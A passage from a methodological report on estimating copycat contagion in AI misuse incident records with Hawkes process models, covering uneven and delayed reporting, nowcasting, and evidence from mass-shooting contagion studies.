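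More importantly, the test checks only whether n rose above 1, not whether there was any contagion. In one record with an outside surge, the true n was 0.65. The model that allowed only n to change estimated it at 0.96 during the surge. The four-model comparison correctly chose an outside surge but estimated n at 0.19, because it counted some of the incidents triggered by the surge as background. At a constant n, these three values would imply average families of 2.9, 25 and 1.2 members. An analyst can therefore identify the cause of a burst correctly and still badly misjudge how much copying there was.

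The records were also much larger than most misuse records. A typical one contained about 750 incidents if it had runaway contagion and about 300 if it had an outside surge. Sornette's formula gives the number of incidents needed for an even chance of detecting that n is above 1 in an episode whose dates are known: about 56 at n = 1.35, 150 at n = 1.2 and 2,000 at n = 1.05. Failing to detect runaway contagion in a sparse record is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't any.

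A model with a constant n can also mislead when there is real runaway contagion. Sornette fitted one to records that included an episode with n at 1.35. The median estimate was 0.96, although n averaged only 0.79 over time. An estimate close to 1 can therefore come from a shifting background with no contagion or from a brief episode of very strong contagion.

### Why a short burst reveals growth better than n

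In the comparison above, the model used the correct memory time, which an analyst of misuse usually won't know. Sornette therefore ran further simulations in which the memory time was correct, wrong by a factor of two, or estimated from the record. In these runs, only n could have an episode.

| Memory time in the model | Runaway contagion detected | Outside surge mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 4% |
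| Estimated from the record | 65% | 4% |
| Twice the true value | 83% | 34% |
| Half the true value | 46% | 0% |

If the assumed memory time is too long, incidents in an outside surge look like late offspring of earlier ones, and the false alarm rate rises from 4 to 34 percent. If it is too short, the model counts real offspring as background incidents. Estimating the memory time avoids both errors but detects fewer real episodes. Sornette didn't report how the four-model comparison performs with a wrong memory time, so it is unclear how much including an outside surge as a rival model would reduce the 34 percent rate.

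Even a successful detection may say little about the size of n. With an exponential kernel, a burst of contagion eventually grows at the rate

γ = (n − 1)/τ

where τ is the memory time. A short record determines γ much better than it determines n or τ. In one simulated record, the fit made the memory time about 2.5 times too long and put n at 1.71, when the contagion that had actually occurred in that record corresponded to 1.28. Yet the two errors canceled out, and the growth rate was almost exactly right.

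Incidents double about every five days if the average delay is 2 days and n = 1.28, but also if the average delay is 5.1 days and n = 1.71. Because γ is positive only when n is above 1, the analyst can be fairly confident that n is above 1, but not about whether it is 1.3 or 1.7. The same trade-off between delay and n explains why, in the previous section, an excess that halved every 4.6 days was compatible with several values of n.

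Outside evidence about the delay would resolve much of this uncertainty, as it did in Sornette's analysis of the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea. In his simulations, the middle half of the estimates of n ran from 1.22 to 1.38 when the memory time was known and from 1.15 to 1.77 when it wasn't. For misuse, such evidence might come from offenders who say what they copied and when they saw it.

### Copycats who take months

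Slow contagion can also be mistaken for background. Suppose n is 0.5, with 0.3 from people who copy within days and 0.2 from people who take many months. If the background is 1 incident per day, the long-run rate is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 per day. A model with no slow copycats, so that n is 0.3, and a background of 1.4 per day gives the same long-run rate, 1.4/(1 − 0.3) = 2 per day. The quick copying is also the same in both versions, so only faint, slow fluctuations distinguish them.

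Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, calculated how severely this limits any estimate of n. He considered kernels with a power-law tail, where the share of offspring still to come after u days falls roughly as 1/u^a. If the tail exponent a is 0.5, that share halves each time the delay quadruples. For exponents between 0 and 1, the error in n, in the worst case over all such kernels, shrinks no faster than

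T^(−a/(2a + 1))

where T is the length of the record. At a = 0.5, this is the fourth root of the length, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If a one-year record had a typical error of 0.2, reducing it to 0.1 would take 16 years. In an ordinary model with short memory, it would take four. At a = 0.25, it would take 64.

Herrera-Marín's simulations show that the limit also matters in practice. He tried to tell n = 0.80 from n = 0.78 in records of about 100,000 events, using a test that was given both candidate models exactly. When the difference was in slow triggering, the test chose the wrong model 40 percent of the time, only a little better than guessing. When the whole kernel was slightly lower instead, it was wrong only 2 percent of the time. With only 30 records per model, these percentages are rough, but the gap between them is far too large to be chance.

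A more flexible kernel doesn't solve the problem. Herrera-Marín also fitted sums of exponentials to longer records with a true n of 0.8 and a background of 0.2. A single exponential gave an n of about 0.61 and a background of 0.385. Four exponentials raised n to 0.78, but adding four more hardly improved it. The fit still counted the remaining slow triggering as background.

Using the correct formula for the kernel avoids the limit. In two test fits with the right power law, the estimates were 0.80 and 0.79. Seismologists can justify such a formula from decades of aftershock records, but there is no comparable evidence for AI misuse. An analyst who assumes one is adding information about slow copycats that the record does not contain. The theory also assumes a constant background, and because the background changes in a real misuse record, the problem is likely to be harder still.

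This affects the excess count as well as its division into direct and triggered incidents. If a jailbreak directly causes 30 incidents and the true n is 0.5, the total excess is 60. An analyst who misses the slow copycats and estimates n at 0.3 would get 43. The model would count the other 17 incidents as background that would have occurred without the jailbreak.

A practical solution is to report how many further incidents each incident triggers within a stated delay, such as 14 days. The data constrain that number far better than n over an unlimited period.

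### The surge in reported breaches in autumn 2026

Total counts, such as those from a recent surge in Japan, reveal little about contagion. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of unauthorized-access breaches that businesses, excluding financial and telecommunications companies, reported to the country's privacy regulator.

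| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to August | 961 | 6.3 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 51.9 |

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks on Japanese companies as powered by AI tools. The 16 days in October had about 730 extra reports compared with the average from April to August, and about 670 compared with September. Either way, the surge is far too large to be chance, but the totals don't include the delays between incidents, so they are compatible with very different explanations.

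Many attackers may have independently begun using the same tools around October 1. In that case, n would be 0, and reports would have jumped to about 52 a day and stayed there, adding up to roughly 830 by October 16. Runaway contagion could have produced the same total if reports had started at September's rate and grown by about 18 percent a day, reaching about 150 a day by October 16. With an average copying delay of two days, that growth would imply an n of about 1.3.

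Daily counts could distinguish a sudden jump from steady growth, but they couldn't show whether steady growth came from contagion, because the background rate would grow in the same way if more attackers independently obtained the tools each day. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A rise in two countries at about the same time fits a common cause, such as better or cheaper tools, but attackers can also copy one another across borders.

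Several reports may also stem from a single attack. The headline of another Nippon.com article, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that some breaches reached companies through their contractors. If an attack on one contractor leads ten of its clients to file reports, those reports inflate n just as duplicate news stories do.

To look for contagion, an analyst would need the date and method of each attack and the name of any contractor involved. The analyst could then count reports of the same attack as one incident and compare whether contagion or a surge caused by an outside event better explains the remaining incidents.

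## Correcting for uneven and delayed reporting

Counting each attack once removes duplicates but does not account for unreported attacks. The reporting probability, p(t), is the chance that an incident occurring at time t enters the record. If it is 0.3, the record contains on average three of every ten incidents. The reason the other seven are missing determines what we can infer about them from the recorded three.

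### How an incident reaches the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

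The pass rates multiply, so if 80 percent of incidents pass each filter, only 26 percent pass all six. If press attention then raises the rate for three of the filters to 95 percent, p rises to 44 percent, although each of those three rates has risen by only 15 percentage points.

The filters favor sudden, novel and dramatic harms to English-speaking individuals with the means to complain. Misuse is less likely to be recorded because attackers don't announce themselves and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Companies rarely report incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. Incident records therefore depend heavily on volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors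 had made 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If a few of them lose interest in a harm, its recorded rate can fall.

Four faults in reporting affect the estimates differently:

| Fault | Excess count | Branching ratio n | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share is missing | Too low, but correct relative to the baseline | Too low | Correct for the whole excess, too long for the kernel |
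| The recorded share rises after a release | Too high | Usually too high | Partly that of the attention |
| Reports arrive late | Too low in a short window | Can be wrong in either direction | Too long if dated by report, too short if recent reports are missing |
| Reporting differs by place, language or victim | Depends on where the extra incidents happen | Too low if copying crosses into poorly covered places | Wrong if misuse moves between well and poorly covered places |

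### The California comparison

The best direct test of an AI incident database against a compulsory record is the California comparison by Abraham and colleagues, described earlier, in which the monthly counts of driverless-car incidents and collisions had a correlation of only 0.123. (The researchers give the overlap as 85 months, although the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

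Some of that weakness is unavoidable with small counts. The California record contains 793 collisions, roughly ten a month, and the database has fewer than one incident a month. Even if the database picked up a random 7 percent of collisions, and monthly collisions had a variance three times their mean, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because whether a month has zero incidents or one is largely luck. The actual correlation is well below that, with a chance error of about 0.11. This suggests that the share of collisions recorded in the database varied, although the database also includes incidents outside California.

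Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the counts. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The phases could not match in 46 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and the California series was never in the phase assigned to such months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

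The clearest example is the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The California record shows six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the database, driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to press coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, and the database series covers other companies too. Still, an analyst relying on the database would have had no sign that the suspension reduced collisions.

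### When a constant share is missing

Suppose the database records each incident with the same probability p, independently of the others. The recorded excess and the recorded baseline are then each p times their true values. If a release adds 60 incidents to a normal 300 and p is 0.3, the database will contain 18 extra incidents on top of 90. The true and recorded increases are both 20 percent. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this property when they compare trends instead of levels.

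The branching ratio doesn't survive so well. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate n from F, the variance of the event count divided by its mean. With a constant background and long counting windows,

F = 1/(1 − n)²

Independent incidents have F = 1, and contagion raises F because families of incidents arrive together. With n = 0.5, F is 4.

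Let N be the true number of incidents in a window and R the number recorded. The mean of R is p times the mean of N. Its variance has two parts. One is p² times the variance of N, and the other is p(1 − p) times the mean of N, which comes from chance in which incidents the database picks up. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

F recorded = pF + 1 − p = 1 + p(F − 1)

With n = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the recorded F is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. An analyst who treats the record as complete gets n = 1 − 1/√1.9 = 0.27, about half the true value. Other combinations give:

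| True n | Apparent n, p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Strong contagion is harder to hide, because large families remain visible even when most of their members are missing.

Missing incidents also make the kernel's delays look longer, because the model connects some of their offspring to an earlier relative. With n = 0.5, p = 0.3 and a true exponential kernel that halves every 1.4 days, the exponential kernel that best fits the recorded pairs halves every 2.0 days. The decay of the total excess after a release doesn't change, because recorded incidents follow the same curve at 30 percent of its height.

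Incomplete reporting does change the estimated split between direct and triggered incidents. In the earlier example of a jailbreak with 30 direct incidents and a total excess of 60, the record contains only 18 of the 60. With an apparent n of 0.27, the model attributes about 13 of those 18 directly to the jailbreak, although the true share is half. The analyst would then underestimate how much misuse could be averted by preventing copying.

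Simulated crime data show how large these errors can get. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a simulation of Bogotá to examine how uneven reporting distorts forecasts of crime hotspots. The simulation generates crimes from a Hawkes process in time and space, then deletes some of them according to each district's reporting rate. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) repeated it and fitted a standard EM model to six years of reported crimes. The fit estimated the background parameter at about 4.5, when its true value was 100. It estimated the decay rate at 0.04 instead of 0.2, so triggering appeared to last five times as long. Integrating the fitted kernel over time and space gives an n of about 0.27, compared with a true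 value of 0.94.

Not all of this error comes from unreported crime. Before applying the reporting rates, the simulation also deletes crimes to match each district's number of victims, and the fit doesn't account for that step either. But all the errors are in the direction that random omission would produce.

### When the share changes after a release

A change in p is more dangerous because it can create an apparent excess when misuse hasn't changed. Suppose 10 incidents happen every day, before and after a release. The database normally records 20 percent of them, but for 30 days after the release it records 40 percent. Recorded incidents rise from 2 a day to 4, so the analyst finds 60 excess incidents over that period.

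A release can raise p in several ways. Journalists look for stories about the new model, and victims who read them are more likely to recognize that AI was involved. The developer may also assign more staff to detecting misuse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models the same mechanism in Baltimore, where the chance of detecting a crime depends on how many officers the police deploy. If a company sends its investigators where it expects misuse, it will find more there even if its expectation was wrong.

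New reporting duties can raise p too, but they have probably had little effect on public databases so far. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require authorities to share incident reports publicly, and that California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a few developers. An analyst with access to the confidential reports would need to allow for a jump in p on the date each duty began.

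The false excess lasts as long as the attention does. If reporters lose interest after three weeks, the Hawkes model will show misuse fading over three weeks. A real rise in misuse can also seem to fade faster than it does, because the tenth case of a new scam is less newsworthy than the first.

Changes in p usually push the estimate of n upward, whereas a constant missing share pushes it downward. Suppose independent incidents still happen 10 times a day, but p alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 from one 30-day month to the next. The expected recorded counts then alternate between 60 and 120. Their mean is 90 and their variance is 990 (90 from chance plus 900 from the alternation), so F is 11. The formula would give n = 0.70 even though there is no contagion. The two errors could cancel out in a real record, but an analyst has no reason to expect that.

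### Late reports

Late reporting causes two problems. The first is that the analyst may know only when someone reported an incident, not when it happened. Allmendinger and colleagues could find a start date for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and had to use the database's date for the other 865. Each day's count then mixes incidents from many earlier days. *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025), a study of epidemics, gives a formula for the expected count on a given day: multiply the number of infections on each earlier day by the probability of a delay that long, then add up the results.

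Take the earlier release that causes 50 additional incidents at a rate of 7.5e^(−0.15t) per day, and suppose reports follow after exponentially distributed delays averaging 10 days. The excess by date of report is

15(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.15t))

The true excess is highest on the day of the release, but the reported excess starts at zero and peaks at about 2.2 a day on day 8. Half of the 50 excess incidents happen within 4.6 days, but half of the reports don't arrive until day 13.9. An analyst who counts reports for the first two weeks finds about 25 of the 44 excess incidents that have occurred, though the total is correct once all the reports arrive.

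The effect on the kernel is less predictable. Deutsch and Ross (2021), in *ABC Learning of Hawkes Processes with Missing or Noisy Event Times*, added random errors to the dates in a simulated record. The estimate of n was 0.38 with the accurate dates and 0.23 with the inaccurate ones, which also gave a kernel that decayed four times as fast. The errors had scrambled the order of parents and offspring, and the estimated decay rate was close to the highest value the fit allowed. If many incidents are reported on the same day, as in a company's threat report, the estimate of n is likely to be too high instead.

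The second problem is that some recent incidents haven't been reported yet, so the count is too low even when every recorded incident has the correct date. If 20 incidents happen every week and delays again average 10 days, the last four weeks of the record will contain about 18, 16, 13 and 6 incidents. A constant rate would therefore look like misuse fading after a release.

In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) measured reporting delays by downloading a database of political violence in Africa every week for almost a year. The June 30 download listed 445 events for the week of June 17, 2024, and a December download listed 870. Events with more deaths appeared sooner, while those in countries with restrictive governments tended to appear later. The researchers emphasize that the undercount affects only recent data and becomes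 negligible once the late reports are in.

### Nowcasting

Nowcasting corrects recent counts by dividing them by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that point. In the example with 20 incidents a week, about 28 percent of the latest week's incidents have been reported, so a count of 6 becomes about 21. The division also magnifies chance variation in the small count, so the estimate for the latest week would typically be off by about 8 incidents.

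*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) jointly estimates the rate of events and the reporting probabilities, and lets both depend on event characteristics. This would suit misuse data if, for example, journalists report deepfakes of celebrities faster than attacks on companies.

An analyst needs to know when each incident first appeared in the database. Razakason and colleagues had to compare weekly downloads to find this date because the database's timestamp changes whenever someone edits an entry. Delays measured only from incidents already in the database are too short on average, since recent incidents with long delays aren't there yet.

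Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to deepfake incidents. For incidents after 2021, they found a median reporting delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7 percent reported within four months. They therefore adjusted the counts for the last four months, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. But they measured the delay until an incident was reported, and it may enter the database much later. As noted earlier, most of the incidents that the database's editors added between May and July 2026 were more than four months old. That batch covers all kinds of harm, not only deepfakes, and includes the Kosovo cases, but it suggests a four-month correction can be too short.

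Nowcasting also assumes that reporting delays haven't changed, which is doubtful just after a release. Suppose press attention doubles the share of incidents reported in their first week from 28 to 56 percent. With 20 incidents a week, the latest count would be 11 instead of 6. A nowcast that still assumed 28 percent would then estimate 40 incidents, twice the true number.

The adjusted counts shouldn't go into a Hawkes fit as if they were real incidents. Multiplying independent counts by five also multiplies F by five, so the formula wrongly gives n = 0.55. It is safer to end the fit a few months before the data were downloaded, or to keep the original incidents and include in the model the share of recent incidents expected to have been reported so far. Neither approach corrects for incidents that nobody ever reports.

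### Differences by place, language and victim

If p, the probability that an incident is recorded, differs between groups, the recorded increase may not match the true one, even if no group's p changes. Suppose a normal month has 100 incidents in English-speaking countries, where p is 0.4, and 300 elsewhere, where p is 0.1. The record then contains 40 incidents from English-speaking countries and 30 from elsewhere. A release adds 100 incidents, a true increase of 25 percent. If they all happen in English-speaking countries, recorded incidents rise from 70 to 110, or 57 percent. If they all happen elsewhere, recorded incidents rise from 70 to 80, or 14 percent.

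Extra incidents can also shift over time to places with less coverage, so a scam that begins in English and then spreads to other languages will seem to die out. If the database misses a scam in Portuguese, English imitations of it will look like background incidents.

Research on crime shows why a single correction may not work even within one city. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes between a victim reporting a crime and the police recording it. In one area, Kensington, police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Crimes against both groups were under-recorded, but only a survey of victims would reveal the crimes that the second group did not report.

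With enough incidents, the analyst can fit a separate background and release effect for each language or region, possibly with a shared kernel, and correct each with its own p. Comparing similar places can identify those with suspiciously few reports. But *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) warns that an unusual reporting pattern isn't an estimate of how much crime went unreported.

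### Estimating p from a second source

Comparing the incident database with a second record can show how many incidents the database misses. Suppose a police unit has a list of 50 AI-assisted frauds, and 15 of them also appear in the database. The database then contains 30 percent of the police cases. If it contains 60 frauds in total, the estimated true number is 60/0.3 = 200. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture.

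Estimating p from the overlap between two lists assumes that a fraud on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are therefore a poor pair. Mengesha and colleagues expect the two databases' sources to overlap substantially, so a widely covered case will probably appear in both, and the estimate of p will be too high. Police files, insurance claims or a survey of victims would depend less on news coverage. The Bogotá simulation took its reporting rates from a victim survey. But fraud victims may not know whether AI was involved, which affects every list they contribute to.

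To check whether a release changed p, the analyst needs to estimate p separately before and after the release. Distinguishing 0.2 from 0.4 takes at least about 40 incidents from the second source in each period, and few misuse records are that large. An easier check is to look at another harm that the same journalists and editors cover but the release couldn't affect. If the recorded count of that harm also doubled, reporting probably changed.

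Company data can serve as a second source for harms that rarely make the news. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. These harms aren't misuse, and a conversation is a much smaller unit than a news story, but the comparison shows how far the two kinds of record can diverge in both level and trend. Counts of two and six are still too small to prove that p rose.

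### Why adjusting for attention can remove real effects

When no second source exists, an analyst can include a measure of public attention in the model, so that a rise in incidents that coincides with a rise in attention isn't counted as a rise in misuse. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes, using Google searches for the word "deepfake". With exposure and the time trend held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88 percent more recorded incidents. The estimate is very uncertain (p-value 0.121), with a 95 percent interval from 15 percent fewer incidents to about four times as many.

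The adjustment is valid only if attention affects reporting without being a result of misuse. That is unlikely after a release. Suppose a new tool doubles the number of deepfakes, the reporting rate doesn't change, and news of the increase raises searches by one standard deviation. The model predicts 88 percent more incidents from the searches alone, so it reduces a true increase of 100 percent to 2/1.88 − 1, or about 6 percent.

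Press coverage can also spread misuse. If people copy a scam because they read about it, controlling for coverage removes part of the effect that the triggering kernel is supposed to measure.

A better measure would track the effort spent finding incidents, such as the number of active contributors to the database or their submissions about unrelated harms. If only search data are available, the analyst can fit the model with and without them. If the two estimates differ greatly, the result depends on whether attention caused the reports or misuse caused the attention. The estimates aren't strict upper and lower limits, though, because the reporting probability p may have changed in ways that searches don't reflect.

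### Fitting the model with missing incidents

In a Hawkes process, an unreported incident can still trigger others, so the exact likelihood has to average over every possible set of missing incidents, which is impractical to calculate. If incidents didn't trigger one another, the analyst could multiply the intensity by p(t) and fit the result to the record.

Deutsch and Ross avoid the calculation by simulating records. Their method is a form of approximate Bayesian computation:

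1. Choose trial values for the background and the kernel.
2. Simulate a complete record from them.
3. Delete each simulated incident with probability 1 − p(t).
4. Compare what is left with the real record, using seven statistics such as the number of incidents, the typical gap and the number of close pairs.
5. Keep the trial values if all seven are close enough, then try new ones.

The values kept form a range of plausible estimates. The same steps would work with a release term or late reports, as long as the analyst can simulate them.

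The researchers tested this by deleting a block from the middle of a record of 150 retweets of a newspaper article. The complete data gave n = 0.65. Ignoring the gap gave 0.80, because a long silence makes the remaining events look more clustered, while the simulation method gave 0.68. The results were less clear for a simulated record in which the detection rate rose steadily from 65 to 90 percent. The corrected fit put the background rate at 0.50, close to the 0.51 from the complete data, while the uncorrected fit gave 0.41. For n, the complete data gave 0.15, the uncorrected fit 0.19 and the corrected fit 0.21. These differences are well within the margin of error, so this test is weak evidence on whether the correction improves n.

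The deletion step requires a value for p(t). Deutsch and Ross suggest that it may sometimes be possible to estimate p(t) from the data, but a misuse record probably won't be enough. In the earlier example, a record of 30 percent of the incidents from a process with n = 0.5 and a kernel that halves every 1.4 days has the same average rate, and the same number of pairs at every gap, as a complete record of a process with n = 0.27 and a kernel that halves every 2.0 days. Only finer details of the clusters could distinguish the two. *Parameter inference for partially observed branching processes* (Baldassarri, Mandjes and Wang, 2026) describes a similar limit in a population where young animals may die before they can reproduce. Researchers can't determine the survival rate from counts of adults alone, no matter how many generations they observe. The parallel is loose because that model concerns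 survival, not reporting.

Das and colleagues also simulate incomplete records, but they train a neural network to distinguish these from real ones and adjust the simulation's parameters until the network can no longer tell them apart. Their method assumes several independent records of the same process, whereas an analyst of AI misuse usually has only one.

### A range of answers

Because p(t) is rarely known, the analyst should calculate the excess for several plausible values. The true rate in each period is the recorded rate divided by that period's p. Suppose the record contains 2 incidents a day before a release and 6 a day for 30 days afterward, and p was 0.2 before the release:

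| p after the release | True incidents per day | Excess over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 |

The recorded excess is 120 in every row. Reporting alone could explain it only if p tripled. That threshold is worth publishing because it doesn't depend on the initial value of p, and readers can judge whether reporting could have changed that much. The corrected excess does depend on the initial value, and would double in every row if p were half as large in both periods.

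If p is constant, n can also be corrected by solving the earlier formula for the true F. An apparent n of 0.27 becomes 0.40 if p is 0.5, 0.50 if p is 0.3, and 0.57 if p is 0.2.

When p is very low, this correction mostly magnifies noise. The driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had a monthly mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so F was 1.2 and the apparent n about 0.09. If the database recorded 7 percent of incidents, the corrected n would be 0.49, even though news of one driverless-car crash doesn't cause another. The chance error in F is about 0.12, so the corrected n could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6.

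## Testing the assumptions about copycats and networks

Even in a complete record, the branching ratio n measures copying only if people copy one another in the way the model assumes. The standard model makes five assumptions:

- Incidents themselves spread the behavior.
- Anyone may copy anyone else.
- Every incident is equally contagious.
- The effects of incidents add up without limit.
- The triggering kernel g stays the same throughout the record, even after a patch or a ban.

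All five assumptions are doubtful for AI misuse, and there are no misuse data for testing them properly. The closest evidence on copycat harm comes from mass killings and school shootings in the United States.

### Mass killings and school shootings

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) fitted a Hawkes-type model with an exponential kernel to daily counts. The baseline followed a running average of the data, so it could change over the years.

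| Events | Number | New events per event (95% interval) | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms, 2006–2013 (four or more killed) | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 13.2 |
| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | 12.9 |
| Shootings with three or more people shot but at most three killed, 2005–2013 | 373 | 0.28 (0.00–0.62) | 38 |

The 13 days are an average delay, and with exponential decay, 37 percent of the copies would come later than that. For the first two series, the model fit significantly better than one without contagion. For the less deadly shootings, the improvement wasn't significant, and Towers and colleagues suggest that such common events are less sensational and therefore less contagious. But the estimate of 0.28 is almost the same as for mass killings, though less certain.

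Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the same killings with 500 simulated records of random dates and found no short-term contagion. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that the test was too weak because it relied mainly on the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. That share would be 69 percent with random dates and 71 percent under the contagion model, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred killings. The full distribution of gaps between killings favored the contagion model, both in the original data and in 102 later killings that the model had not been fitted to. This answers the criticism well, but the contagion model also had a drifting baseline while the rival model had a constant rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate copying.

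Other studies found little evidence of contagion. King and Jacobson, in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and concluded that they were spread evenly over time. Diouane and Silver's *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026) reports that a 2025 analysis by King, Jacobson and a colleague found no prominent contagion in public mass killings, but some sign of a subtle effect.

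The 2026 paper *When severe violence becomes a script* argues that the studies don't directly contradict each other because they measure different things. That is true of some, but Lankford and Tomek used the same killings as Towers and colleagues to answer the same question. The distinction is more useful for separating event counts from studies of individual offenders. Diouane and Silver cite research on shooters with a known role model. Nearly 80 percent attacked more than a year after the role model did, and the average gap was about eight years. A kernel that fades within weeks would count almost all of these copycats as background.

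*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) estimates the shape of the kernel from the data and finds much more contagion.

| Dataset | Shootings | n | Triggered within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

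They conclude that an exponential kernel fades too quickly to capture slow copying. But they held the background constant and allowed delays of many months, which makes a slow change in the background look like contagion. In the Brady data, the events the model failed to explain cluster in 2008 to 2010, as they would if the background had changed. The 14-day figures are less vulnerable to this problem, but they range from 0.01 to 0.59, partly because each dataset defines a mass shooting differently. Short-term contagion in mass killings is therefore plausible but not established, even after a decade of work on records about as large as the best AI misuse records.

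### Copying a post rather than an incident

People who copy a misuse incident usually learn of it from a post, a shared prompt or a news story, none of which appear in the incident record. The branching ratio n is therefore the average number of such items an incident produces, multiplied by the average number of further incidents each item inspires. If one incident in five leads to a widely read post and each post inspires 2.5 further incidents, n is 0.5. If a forum's moderators remove half the posts, n falls to 0.25, even though readers are as willing to copy as before. A post about an incident that never happened can also inspire real ones, which the model will count as background.

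If news coverage of shootings leads to more shootings, less coverage should lead to fewer. A simple comparison can't test this because shootings also cause coverage. According to The Trace (2023), the economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker avoided this problem by using natural disasters, which push other stories off the evening news. They counted segments about shootings on ABC's *World News Tonight* and found that more coverage predicted more shootings for up to a month. When disasters displaced the coverage, fewer shootings followed. The method assumes that disasters affect shootings only through the news, which may not hold if they also close schools and keep people at home.

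The criminologist James Alan Fox and four co-authors reached the opposite conclusion. The Trace reports that they measured coverage in more than a dozen newspapers, on television and on the Associated Press wire. Public mass shootings caused a spike in coverage, especially in the first three days, but the spikes didn't lead to more shootings. They included only shootings in public places, so their sample was smaller and they could have missed a modest effect.

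For AI misuse, an outage at a forum where people share prompts could serve the same purpose as the natural disaster. If the outage was unrelated to misuse and copying fell while the forum was down, the forum was probably spreading the behavior. Press coverage is harder to study this way because it also affects how many incidents are recorded.

### Who copies whom

The standard model pools everyone into a single group. Suppose each incident in group A triggers an average of 0.9 more in A, each incident in group B triggers an average of 0.1 more in B, and neither group copies the other. A release that directly causes 15 incidents in each group then leads to a total of 150 in A and 17 in B. The pooled model can match the combined total of 167 with n = 0.82. But if the next release directly causes 30 incidents in B alone, the total will be about 33, while the pooled model will again predict 167.

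A multivariate Hawkes process gives each group its own intensity and has one kernel for each ordered pair of groups. For group B, the intensity is

λ_B(t) = μ_B(t) + Σ g_AB(t − aᵢ) + Σ g_BB(t − bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the dates of earlier incidents in A and B. The kernel g_AB describes how an incident in A affects B, and g_BB describes how an incident in B affects later incidents in B. Group A has a matching equation with g_AA and g_BA, so the model allows influence to run in only one direction. The area under each kernel is the branching ratio for that pair. A single branching ratio can exceed 1 without runaway growth. For example, if nobody copies within their own group and each A incident triggers two in B on average, the families still die out as long as each B incident triggers fewer than 0.5 in A on average.

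The model can only estimate links between groups in the record. Suppose a hidden forum gets one new post every ten days on average. Each post leads to an average of three incidents in group A one day later and three in group B three days later, perhaps because someone has to translate it. The two groups have no contact with each other. Incidents in B still tend to follow incidents in A by two days, so a least-squares fit to the daily counts would estimate that each A incident triggers 0.75 incidents in B. The fit would show no effect of B on A, which makes the false link look more like real influence. The model would predict that stopping group A prevents three quarters of the incidents in B, when it would prevent none.

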